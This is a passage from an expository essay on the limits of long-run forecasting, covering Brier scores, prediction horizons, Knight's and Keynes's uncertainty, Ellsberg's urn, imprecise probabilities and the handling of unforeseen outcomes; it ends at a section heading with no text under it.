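# Predictability limits in long-run forecasting: why some futures cannot be forecast and what that implies for planning

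## What it means to say that a future cannot be forecast

Long-run forecasting is the practice of stating, years or decades in advance, what will happen or how probable it is. Its success varies widely. Astronomers give the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, while economists often miss a recession only months away. Researchers study predictability limits to find out which questions about the future have useful answers, how far ahead, and what prevents useful answers to the others.

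A claim that some future cannot be forecast has a definite meaning only if it specifies the question, the forecaster's information and computing power, and the forecast distance, which is how far ahead the event lies. People who leave these out tend to talk past one another. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, complain that enthusiasts cite success on easy questions, such as a film's takings a few days ahead, as evidence that forecasters will also be able to answer hard ones, such as which film will be next year's blockbuster. They say critics make the opposite mistake when they conclude from the failure to foresee financial crises that predictive modelling is useless in general.

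### Three questions about 2050

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 faces three questions about 2050. What will the average July temperature be in a certain city? Will it rain there on 15 July? Who will win Brazil's presidential election, which falls that year if the present four-year cycle holds? The same forecaster is looking about equally far ahead in all three cases, so only the question differs.

The average temperature is the easiest to forecast. Averaging over 31 days cancels most day-to-day variation, and what remains depends largely on the season, the city's location and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. A forecaster can take the past average, add the warming that climate models give for an assumed path of emissions, and state a range of a few degrees. The assumption matters because emissions depend on what people decide to do. IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change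 and Weather?* (2007), an explainer from the United Nations' climate panel, identifies a common confusion in asking how scientists can predict the climate in 50 years when they cannot predict the weather in a few weeks. Climate is average weather, so the two forecasts concern different quantities.

Whether an event can be forecast depends partly on how far ahead it is and what tools the forecaster has. Nothing anyone can measure in 2026 distinguishes 15 July 2050 from other July days, so in one sense nobody can forecast whether it will rain in a particular city that day. But if rain has fallen there on 30% of July days, and nothing suggests a large change, then 30% is a sensible estimate. Two days before the date, a forecaster with satellites and a weather model will do much better. A forecaster in 1850, without those tools, would have done little better two days ahead than twenty years ahead.

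Even assigning probabilities to the possible winners of Brazil's 2050 presidential election is hard. A candidate who will be 40 then is 16 now, so nobody can list all the possible names, and parties may merge, split or disappear. Whether the winner will come from the party then in office is a simpler question with two possible answers, but Brazil has held only about ten direct presidential elections since 1989 from which to estimate the odds. A century of weather records, by comparison, contains 3,100 July days. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call it "far-fetched" to suppose that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead. They think it less far-fetched to forecast things that change slowly, such as national borders or which states have nuclear weapons.

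Whether politics can be predicted depends on the question, and a forecaster can often make a hopeless question answerable by making it less specific. The essay *Predictions*, on forecasting in the social sciences, distinguishes forecasts by how ambitious they are. A forecast may name a single event at a given time, give a range for a variable, assign probabilities to a set of scenarios, give only the direction of a change, or estimate the share of cases in a group that will turn out a certain way. The essay ranks single events among the hardest to foresee and the near-term continuation of stable trends among the most defensible forecasts.

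The question must also be clear enough to have an answer, since some apparent failures of foresight are only disputes over wording. Tetlock and colleagues apply the clairvoyance test, which requires that a clairvoyant who could see the whole future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will Iran be a nuclear power?" fails because a state may have a weapon without testing it, or test one without declaring it.

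### Limits in principle and limits in practice

In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every particle, and can analyze all of this. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past.

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) separates three abilities of Laplace's intellect, which philosophers call the demon. The demon can calculate without limit, knows the system's true laws, and knows its exact starting state. A forecaster may lack any of the three. In the paper, the demon has two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The senior apprentice knows the true laws but has slightly inaccurate observations, while the junior apprentice has both inaccurate observations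 and a slightly wrong model. How much these inaccuracies degrade a forecast depends on how fast errors grow in the system.

*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) argues that the common reading of Laplace's passage as a boast about what science can achieve is a straw man, and the text supports this. Laplace writes that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he describes. He holds that the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference is human ignorance. Forecasters use probability because of that ignorance, and it depends partly on what people don't know and partly on what they do. His example is a comet whose long tail spread terror through Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning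 of 1759. The comet was just as regular in 1456, when nobody could have predicted its return.

The people of 1456 faced a limit in practice, which better theory, instruments or machines can remove. A limit in principle would remain despite any such improvement. The usual candidate for such a limit is chance in nature. If physical events are partly random, even Laplace's intellect could offer only probabilities, although Frigg and colleagues note that these would be perfect.

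Even if Laplace was right that every event follows from earlier ones, the future could still be impossible for anyone living in it to forecast. No one inside the world can measure every particle exactly, and some processes may allow no shortcut, so that a computer simulating them step by step finishes no sooner than the events themselves. For a planner, whether the universe is deterministic matters much less than whether anybody could get the necessary information and finish the calculation before the decision is due.

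It is hard to tell from a record of failed forecasts which kind of limit caused them. Martin and colleagues compare the two kinds to a comet and a die. If society resembles a comet, more data and better models will eventually correct the errors, but if it resembles a die, even a perfect forecast gives only the odds and leaves a large error in each single case. The comparison is useful but slightly loose, since a die obeys mechanics too. A gambler who must bet before the die leaves the hand cannot predict the throw, but someone with a fast camera might predict it better. Calling something "inherently unpredictable" therefore assumes a limit on what the forecaster may observe, and when.

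Salganik and Narayanan (2024) hoped to find ways to measure the error that no improvement could remove, but report in *Limits to prediction*, the reading for a Princeton course, that they did not succeed. They instead list mechanisms that they expect better data and algorithms never to overcome fully. Some of these concern the observer, whose data on evictions, for example, may cover tenants thoroughly but omit how aggressive their landlords are. Examples are also limited, since there are only about eight billion people to learn from, and past relationships change, as people's response to epidemics did after covid-19. They contrast this with sorting pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, where the picture already contains the answer and examples are nearly endless. The list is a set of reasoned expectations, which is about as much as anyone can claim here. A bad track record shows only that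 forecasters failed with the means they had, so concluding that nobody could ever succeed requires a separate argument about the system being forecast.

### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. To judge the probabilities, one has to score many forecasts together.

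The most common score comes from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens. The figure for a whole record is the average over its forecasts. The original formula, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out, adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

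Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. A line of algebra shows that this one has the property. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really assigns to the event. The score that she expects from stating f is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when f equals q, so she minimizes her expected error by stating her true belief. The second term does not depend on f. It is the error she must expect even when she states her true belief, and it varies greatly with the probability of the event. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.21 for a 30% chance, and about 0.01 for a 1% chance. An excellent score on rare events may therefore reflect only how rare the events were.

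This is why a raw score says little until one compares it with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster has to beat. Two common baselines are "nothing changes" and "the past frequency continues". Skill is accuracy above that of the baseline. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, an online guide from the World Meteorological Organization, expresses skill as a proportional improvement, which for the Brier score comes to

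skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means that the baseline did better. Brier's own example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the single-term version of his score, the forecaster averaged 0.095. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, which gives a skill score of about 0.55. Ten cases are far too few to establish anything, and the 30% baseline was calculated from the outcomes themselves. A constant forecast of 20%, which Brier supposes a forecaster might have taken from climate records, would have scored 0.22.

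A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that rain falls on 30% of the days for which she said 30% and on 90% of the days for which she said 90%. Calibration is only part of good forecasting. Suppose rain falls on 60 of 200 July days in the city of the earlier example. A forecaster who says 30% every day is well calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. She is equally well calibrated, and her forecasts are more useful because they separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not.

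| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Skill score against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | No | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 days | Yes | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The second and third forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the second only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so anyone who has the climate records learns nothing from her. The third can tell wet days from dry ones. Meteorologists call this ability resolution, and WMO notes that a forecast that only repeats the climate average has none.

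### The prediction horizon

The third forecaster has less evidence the further ahead she predicts. One day ahead, she can say 90% or 10%. About a week ahead, her honest forecasts are less extreme, perhaps 50% on some days and 20% on others. Eventually she has no reason to treat one day differently from the next, so she forecasts 30% every day. Her Brier score has then risen to 0.21 and her skill is zero, although she is as well calibrated as before. The prediction horizon is the forecast distance beyond which no available method beats a simple baseline on a given question.

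The idea comes from meteorology. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a study of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, defines the horizon as the lead time at which a probabilistic forecast stops being more skilful than the climate record. According to the abstract of a talk by the centre's Roberto Buizza (CMA Library, 2017), the horizon is between 16 and 23 days for the weather at one place and moment. It is much longer for averages over wide areas and long periods.

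The word "available" ties the horizon to current methods, so the horizon can lengthen as they improve. The horizon also depends on the baseline, and a badly chosen one makes skill look easy to achieve. Tetlock and colleagues remark, for example, that nobody needed to be a genius to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons. A horizon can be measured only where many forecasts have come due, which is rare for forecasts made 25 years ahead.

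An event beyond the horizon may still have a good probability estimate. No gambler can beat the baseline of one in six on a fair die, but one in six is an excellent number to bet with. A forecast can also be accurate without showing skill. "Nothing changes" is correct about most national borders in most decades, so an expert who repeats it will usually be right without adding anything. Of the three questions about 2050, only the July average lies within the horizon, since a forecaster who allows for warming should beat one who projects the old average. Rain on 15 July and the election both lie beyond it, but the base rate for rain is sound, while the base rate for the election is itself in doubt.

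### Why forecasts fail

Forecasts of the distant future fail for several reasons. Sometimes the possible outcomes are known but no evidence establishes their odds, which the economist Frank Knight called unmeasurable uncertainty. Sometimes the actual outcome is one nobody had thought of, so nobody gave it a probability. In some systems, a small error in the starting measurements or in the model grows until the forecast is useless. Some events depend on knowledge that no one has yet discovered, and a forecaster who could state that knowledge in full would already have made the discovery. People also act on forecasts, and their actions can cause or prevent the predicted event. Finally, the future may depend on agents more intelligent than the forecaster, whose choices she could work out in detail only if she could reason as well as they do.

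## Known odds, unknown odds and the dispute over whether every event has a probability

Knight came to the subject by asking why some businesses make a profit. If business people knew the odds of everything that could go wrong, he reasoned, they would count the expected losses among their costs, and competition would push prices down to cost. Champagne makers can treat burst bottles as an ordinary expense because the share that bursts in each cellar hardly varies. The owner of a single building cannot treat fire that way, though an insurer with thousands of buildings can.

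Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) describes three ways of arriving at a probability. A mathematician can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer has to count how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation resembles too few others. He estimates how the venture will turn out, and then how far he can trust that estimate. Knight calls the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

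Knight did not think the border between known and unknown odds was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so a person who accepts a loose enough likeness can always find some class of similar cases, such as past factory extensions. He thought it more promising to group one person's judgements, whatever their subject, and see how often that person is right. Employers do this informally when they choose a manager, and forecasters can do it with numbers by keeping a calibration record. This can make some of what Knight called uncertainty measurable, although a person who makes 25-year forecasts will need decades to build much of a record.

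Knight also weakened the distinction by conceding that, when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether anyone has measured the odds. Suppose one man knows that an urn holds three red balls to every black one, while another knows only that it holds both colours. Knight says that the second man, if he has to bet, must act as if the chances were equal. The remaining differences are the evidence behind the number and whether losses will even out over many cases.

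Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, took a harder line, arguing that for some events there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

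People have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. According to Keynes, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, trust that current prices already sum up future prospects correctly, and copy everyone else. Opinions formed this way have little basis and can change suddenly, which he thought partly explains why investment rises and falls so sharply.

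The items on Keynes's list differ more in predictability than he allows. A forecaster in 1937 could have used decades of copper prices to give a wide range for future prices with some confidence. She had no comparable record for the fate of private wealth, which depended on wars and revolutions still to come. Keynes made a more careful claim in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, where he argued that probabilities do not always allow numerical comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. On this view, someone can judge that South Korea is more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear weapon without being able to say how likely either is.

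### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a hypothetical urn of 90 balls to examine unknown odds. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets on its color pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
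| 1 | red | 30 |
| 2 | black | anywhere from 0 to 60 |
| 3 | red or yellow | anywhere from 30 to 90 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 60 |

Offered bet 1 or bet 2, most people take bet 1. Offered bet 3 or bet 4, most take bet 4. Each choice looks sensible, since in both cases they pick the bet whose odds they know. Now suppose that such a person has a definite probability for each colour, and call these r, b and y. All the bets pay the same prize, so if she wants the money she should choose whichever is likelier to win. Her first choice then implies

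r > b.

Her second implies

b + y > r + y,

and taking y from both sides leaves b > r. She would have to think red likelier than black and black likelier than red. No values of r, b and y satisfy both conditions, whatever she believes about the mix, and a dislike of gambling doesn't explain her choices either, because the prize is identical throughout.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, calls such situations ambiguous and describes the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly". He presented his examples to leading economists and statisticians at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, chose in line with a single set of probabilities. Others broke this rule and stood by their choices after realising it. They included Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice these choices violate. A minority preferred the bets with unknown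 odds in both pairs, which also fits no single set of probabilities, and Ellsberg thought them just as reasonable.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, answered in the same journal issue. He proposed tossing a fair coin before the draw. Under plan A, heads gives you bet 1 and tails gives you bet 4. Under plan B, heads gives you bet 2 and tails gives you bet 3. A person with the common preferences likes plan A's bet better whichever way the coin lands. But if the ball is red, plan A wins only on heads and plan B only on tails. If it is black, plan A wins only on tails and plan B only on heads. If it is yellow, both win only on tails. Each plan therefore has a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and it is hard to see why anyone should pay to have one instead of the other.

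Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. It removes the ambiguity, which is how both plans reach 50%, but a person offered only bets 1 and 2 still faces it. Still, Raiffa's example makes it harder to call the common choices plainly rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with an earlier critique that existing theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to show that these choices are rational. Later experimenters have found the same pattern many times, but their results show only how people choose and don't settle whether the choices are rational.

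### The case that every event has a probability

Savage's theory completed work that Frank Ramsey began in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti began independently in 1931. All three treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which her choices reveal. They applied this definition both to repeatable events, such as a throw of a die, and to events that can happen only once.

The probability that South Korea will acquire nuclear weapons by the end of 2051 cannot be calculated by counting balls in an urn. To pass the clairvoyance test, "acquire" here means that the country has exploded a nuclear device or announced that it possesses one. South Korea ran a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. It has a large nuclear power industry and a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons.

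A follower of Savage could measure a forecaster's probability by offering her a choice between two bets. Each pays $100 in 2052, one if South Korea acquires the weapon and the other if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls whose contents she knows. She prefers the urn when it holds 60 red balls and the bet on South Korea when it holds none, so she must switch somewhere in between. If she has no preference at nine red balls, her probability is 9%. Both bets pay on the same date, so the long wait does not distort her answer.

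The betting argument is meant to show that such numbers must obey the rules of probability. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if South Korea acquires the weapon and another pays $1 if it does not. The forecaster is willing to buy or sell the first at 30 cents and the second at 80 cents. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets $1 back and loses ten cents whatever South Korea does. If her prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her and made the same profit. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1. Similar bets guarantee her a loss unless her price for "red or yellow" equals her price for red plus her price for yellow. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

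Defenders of this theory can also explain much of what Knight and Keynes wanted to say. Suppose one urn is known to be half red and another has an unknown mix. A person who considers every mix equally likely in the second urn gives red a 50% chance in both. If she then sees ten draws from each urn, with the ball put back every time, and all of them are red, she stays at 50% for the known urn but moves to about 92% for the other. Her beliefs therefore do distinguish known odds from guessed odds, through how readily they respond to evidence. Before the first draw, however, the theory gives her no reason to prefer betting on one urn over the other.

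The Dutch book argument shows only that a forecaster's prices should be consistent, not that they are accurate. She could price a ticket paying $1 if Ireland acquires nuclear weapons at 90 cents, and a ticket paying $1 if it does not at 10 cents. Those prices are consistent, but she will very probably lose money by trading at them. The argument also assumes that every ticket has a single price at which she is willing either to buy or to sell it.

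### Refusing both sides of the bet

The forecaster may refuse to trade at some prices. Suppose she will buy the ticket on South Korea for 4 cents or less, sell it for 20 cents or more, and do nothing at any price in between. Nobody can build a Dutch book against her. Selling the ticket at 20 cents amounts to buying the opposite ticket at 80 cents, so she never pays more than 84 cents for the pair, which always pays $1.

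An imprecise probability describes her belief as a range, here 4% to 20%. A gap between buying and selling prices can have other causes. For example, she may have a precise opinion but suspect that the bookmaker knows more than she does. In a London School of Economics thesis, Bradley criticises Dutch book arguments and defends imprecise probabilities as the better model of uncertain belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the full theory, in which a belief is a set of probability functions and an event's lowest and highest probabilities only summarise it. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, black and yellow each have a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Those two ranges alone don't show that "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, but the full set does, because the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every function.

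With a set of this kind, neither of the common choices is a mistake, because some functions in the set favour bet 1 over bet 2 and others favour bet 2. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* finds that sets of probabilities can make the choices permissible, but that this requires giving up the axiom that a person can rank any two options. It also finds that permissibility does not explain why most people had a firm preference, so something else must. One possible explanation is the caution that Ellsberg saw in people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests.

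Imprecise beliefs can also make learning difficult. When evidence arrives, the holder of an imprecise belief updates every function in the set. In the example of the urn of unknown mix, if each function's initial estimate has the weight of two earlier draws, the range for red runs from 0% to 100% before any draws and, sensibly, from 83% to 100% after ten red draws in a row. But if the set also includes a function that starts at 1% and gives that estimate the weight of a million draws, the lower end will hardly move. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a summary from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, confirms that the usual updating rule runs into trouble when the initial set is too wide or contains functions that respond too little to evidence. Anyone who starts with every conceivable opinion will learn nothing. Someone has to decide which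 opinions to leave out, which takes much the same judgement as picking a single number.

According to the same summary, precise and imprecise reasoners generally come to behave alike once they have plenty of evidence of the same type. Someone drawing from an urn can gather that much evidence in an afternoon, but someone forecasting events involving nuclear weapons may see only one new case in a generation.

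### A choice must still be made

Defenders of precise probabilities object that refusing a bet is itself a choice, and may be a bad one. The philosopher Adam Elga turned this into an argument, which the forecaster's prices can illustrate. Someone offers her the ticket on South Korea for 10 cents. She thinks it might be worth only 4, so she is free to decline. She is then offered the opposite ticket for 85 cents, and is free to decline that too, because she thinks it might be worth only 80. Together the tickets cost 95 cents and pay $1 for certain, so by declining both she gives up a certain profit of five cents.

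A person with a single probability can't make this mistake. She buys the first ticket if her probability is above 10% and the second if it is below 15%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

The forecaster can answer that she would have bought both tickets if she had looked at the offers together, and that she can adopt a plan to do so. Elga argues that she may then have to treat the second ticket differently depending on what she did with the first, although her opinion of South Korea hasn't changed. Philosophers still dispute whether this is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. On that theory, which is the prevailing view, a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option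 with the highest total. Chandler, writing on Elga's argument, notes that models with sets of probabilities have become increasingly influential in fields from statistics to engineering and economics.

The dispute has also reached general readers. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, side with Knight and Keynes. They discuss the 2011 meetings where advisers told President Obama how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The estimates ranged from below 50% to 95%, and Obama concluded that it was a toss-up. Kay and King think that the numbers obscured how little anyone knew, and that a leader in this position does better to ask what is going on. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same episode. They argue that a spread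 of estimates from informed people is evidence, and that combining the estimates would have given a figure well above 50%.

Tetlock and Gardner have the stronger argument in this case, because "a toss-up" is also a probability, and a less careful one than the advisers' figures. But the advisers had months of surveillance of a single building to draw on, and what they were judging was already either true or false. Kay and King's complaint is stronger for questions about what governments will do decades from now.

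### What a 9% chance of a South Korean bomb would mean

A forecaster estimating the chance that South Korea will acquire nuclear weapons might begin with past frequencies. Of the roughly 180 states without nuclear weapons in 2001, only North Korea had acquired them by 2025, which suggests a chance of about 0.6% over 25 years. But South Korea is also one of about 30 states, by common counts, that have seriously explored building a bomb. Ten of them succeeded, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. That suggests a chance nearer 33%, although most of the ten acquired their weapons during the Cold War, and some took longer than 25 years.

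The two figures differ by a factor of more than fifty, and the forecaster cannot tell from the records which group is the right one. This is Knight's difficulty with the factory. She can narrow the gap by argument. A threatening neighbour and technical skill make a bomb more likely than for most states, while the American alliance and the consequences of breaking a treaty make it less likely. She might end with a range of 4% to 20%. Her single best estimate might be 9%, but another careful person with the same evidence could say 15%, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

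How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a neighbouring government can pay now for a precaution that would save it money if South Korea did acquire the weapon. If the precaution would save 50 times its cost, it is worth buying at any probability above 2%, so everyone whose estimate falls in the range would buy it. If it would save only twice its cost, it is worth buying only above 50%, so no one in the range would buy it. The forecaster knows enough to make both decisions, so it is wrong to say of them that we simply do not know.

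If the precaution would save ten times its cost, the threshold is 10%, which lies inside the range. The government should therefore buy it at a probability of 15% but not at 9%. The precise theory gives an answer, but one that depends on a difference no evidence supports. An imprecise probability makes clear that the evidence does not settle the matter, but the government must still decide whether to buy. Planning methods include rules for making this choice, but none removes the difficulty. Bradley considers several of these rules for climate decisions, reaches largely negative conclusions, and finds that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

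Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage were right that one can always get a probability for an event. The comparison with an urn will produce one from anybody willing to keep choosing, including a person who has never heard of South Korea. It would also produce one for Keynes's copper price, and for the first letter of the last word in a book that nobody has opened. Having a probability is therefore a poor sign of knowledge. Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that neither assigning a probability nor reflecting further can make up for a lack of information.

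Whether the 9% is informative depends on what would have changed it. If the forecaster would have said 9% for Ireland too, her number has nothing to do with South Korea. If she gives Ireland 0.1%, she is at least claiming to tell the two apart, and a record of many such forecasts could show whether she can. That record might confirm her ranking of the two countries without settling whether South Korea's chance was nearer 4% or 20%. All of this assumes that she has described the event correctly in advance. Even an imprecise probability requires a list of possible outcomes, such as the colours in Ellsberg's urn, which were all known before the draw.

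## Outcomes nobody has listed, and how forecasters tell them from uncertain ones

When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. One of the best reasons to choose hydropower was that burning coal warms the climate, but that reason played no part in the decision. Although scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the 19th century, few people knew of it before the 1970s. The Icelanders had not considered a warmer climate at all, which is different from judging it improbable.

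Unawareness means not having thought of a possible outcome, and so not having given it any probability, high or low. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call it limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. By their standard, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of something she knows but has overlooked, as well as something nobody has discovered.

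### Why evidence cannot add to the list

Evidence can raise the probability of an unlikely hypothesis, but not of one that was never listed. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use the example of a food inspector checking whether a restaurant takes the required precautions. She assumes that 1% of dishes from a careful kitchen carry salmonella, against 20% from a careless one, and at first considers both kinds of kitchen equally likely. Her test strips show salmonella in all five dishes she orders. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵ (about one in 3,000) if it is careless.

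Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The inspector should now consider a careless kitchen about 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one.

Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, so that every dish would test positive. If she had given this a 1% chance at the start, the five results would have raised it to 98%. Even a starting chance of one in a thousand would have risen to 86%. But she had not thought of it, so she had no probability to update with Bayes' rule, and sixty more positive dishes would only have made her more confident that the kitchen was careless.

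### "Something else"

One remedy is to end every list with "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a list of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms ends with "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it moves from the catch-all to the list, and a smaller catch-all remains.

A hypothesis with so little content is hard to update. The inspector would need to know how probable five positive tests are if "something else" is true. That probability is 100% for contaminated strips, perhaps 60% for one bad delivery of chicken, and some other figure for each explanation she hasn't thought of. She would have to average over all these explanations without knowing what they all are or how much weight each deserves. Even if she gives "something else" a probability of only 1% at the start,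 the probability of a careless kitchen after five positive tests could be almost 100% or less than 2%, depending on that unknown average.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both quantities as symbols. Let τ be the starting probability of the catch-all and x the probability of the evidence E if the catch-all is true. For any listed hypothesis Hᵢ, the updated probability is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [Σ P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ) + τx],

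where the sum runs over all the listed hypotheses. Nobody can calculate this without τ and x. But every listed hypothesis has the same denominator, which cancels when the inspector compares two of them. She can still say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one, though not that it is likely. Many forecasts built on a few scenarios are in the same position, since they rank the scenarios without establishing that any of them will happen.

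The statistician George Barnard put a more basic objection to Savage in a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. He argued that probabilities add up to one only over all the possibilities, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a person can form a definite idea of "everything else", because that would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for the broad class of outcomes that the person suspects she has missed.

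### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient has influenza and a 40% chance that he has a cold. A colleague mentions a newly discovered virus with the same symptoms, and the doctor gives it 25%. Influenza and a cold must now share the remaining 75%. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose shrinking all the old probabilities in the same proportion.

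| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 60% | 60% × 0.75 = 45% |
| Cold | 40% | 40% × 0.75 = 30% |
| New virus | not listed | 25% |

Influenza remains one and a half times as likely as a cold. The method gets its name because it reverses ordinary Bayesian learning. If a test later rules out the new virus, the doctor uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of influenza from 45% back to 60%, and that of a cold from 30% back to 40%.

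Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about choices. If two bets have the same payoff whenever the new possibility is true, a person should rank them as she did before she heard of it. A doctor who preferred a $100 bet on influenza to a $100 bet on a cold should still prefer it if neither bet pays out when the illness is the new virus. The theory does not determine the 25%. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory also leaves starting probabilities to the individual. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs the number.

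Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails as a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He suspects an affair. Someone else suggests the two may be planning his surprise party. Suppose he had put 80% on an affair and 20% on ordinary friendship, and now gives the party 50%. Shrinking the old figures in proportion leaves 40% for an affair and 10% for friendship without a party. But people who plan a party together are also just friends, so friendship now has 60% in all, and the odds have moved from four to one for an affair to three to two against.

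The rule therefore works for narrow possibilities that exclude one another and the new possibility, but it can fail for broader claims that the new possibility bears on. Steele and Stefánsson cite special relativity, which changed physicists' views on an existing question, whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Forecasts about the distant future are mostly broad claims like this, so a discovery can reverse which of them seem more likely as well as lower their probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

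### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

People cannot list the outcomes they are unaware of, but they can learn where surprises tend to occur. Steele and Stefánsson expect surprises in new or very complex situations, and consider radical technological change a prime example. In the late 1960s, when scientists sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not foresee pocket computers with access to most of human knowledge.

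Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried at anywhere near the necessary scale. A policymaker might think it better than doing nothing in every outcome she can list, and still reject it because of outcomes she may have missed. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 90% and an average benefit of 10 units, while she gives the catch-all for unlisted outcomes a probability of 10% and an average loss of 100 units. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she should decline.

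Anyone can reverse the answer by changing the 10% to 5%. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how choices can reveal a person's belief about the chance of discovering unknown consequences, but that belief may still be a bad one. For consistency, Steele and Stefánsson also require that her probability today equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold once she is more aware. If she expects later discoveries to raise her estimate of the chance of serious harm from 10% to 20% on average, she should already say 20%.

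### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

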